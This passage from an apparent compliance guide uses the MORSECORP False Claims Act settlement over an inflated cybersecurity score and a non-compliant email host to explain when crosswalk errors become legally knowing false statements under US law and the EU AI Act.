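| June 2023 | The company updated its score |

The reported score was six points below the maximum, and the consultant's was 252 below. A gap this large is hard to explain with a few borderline judgements. Two wrong links among 38 would normally change a score much less.

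The timing of the correction matters as well as the size of the error. *For Better or MORSE*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the settlement as the first under this Act based on a defence contractor's failure to re-evaluate and promptly update its own score after an outside assessor produced a lower one. The contractor updated its score eleven months after the consultant's warning.

MORSECORP's email service raised a problem closer to mapping. The contractor was responsible for ensuring that its email host met security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services. From 2018 to 2022, it used an outside host without doing so. It also didn't ensure that the host complied with the Defense Department's rules on matters such as reporting cyber incidents. In its account, the Department of Justice doesn't say that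 anyone broke into the email.

An AI company that builds on someone else's model is in a similar position if its supplier is certified under one standard and its customer's contract requires a different one. NIST's warning about equivalence applies too, so the company needs evidence beyond the crosswalk that the supplier's controls do what the contract requires.

A whistleblower brought the original lawsuit and received $851,000 of the settlement. People who work on compliance files are often the first to notice a bad link, so a company that ignores their corrections takes both a legal and a technical risk.

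### Honest mistakes and false statements

The allegation against MORSECORP was that it knew it hadn't complied with its contracts. Under the False Claims Act, knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but an honest mistake isn't enough. In *SuperValu* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed.

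The legal significance of a crosswalk error can therefore change when the company learns of it, even if the table stays the same. Suppose the hiring company's analyst honestly believes that the test of men's and women's names covers every kind of discrimination in the control, and the company tells a government customer that it meets the control. The error alone wouldn't make that statement fraudulent. But if an auditor then explains that the test didn't cover age or disability, and the company repeats the claim in its next invoice, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

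A company also can't protect itself by refusing to check the crosswalk. If it buys one, ignores the vendor's warning that the links need review, and tells customers that it meets every control, a court might find reckless disregard. It is less clear how much checking would be enough, and MORSECORP doesn't resolve this because the case settled without a court ruling on liability.

Good faith has a more limited effect under the EU AI Act. A provider of high-risk software that lacks a required record once the duties apply is in breach, even if a crosswalk convinced it that the record existed. Authorities consider whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently when they set the fine. The Act has a separate fine for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, so a company that sends a regulator its crosswalk instead of the underlying evidence could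 face that fine too.

The same records help under all these laws. If a company keeps the reason for each link, the name of the person who approved it and the edition of each document, it can show what it believed and why. It also needs a list of the customers and authorities who received claims based on each link. Without that list, it could correct the table but miss a false claim in a customer's contract.
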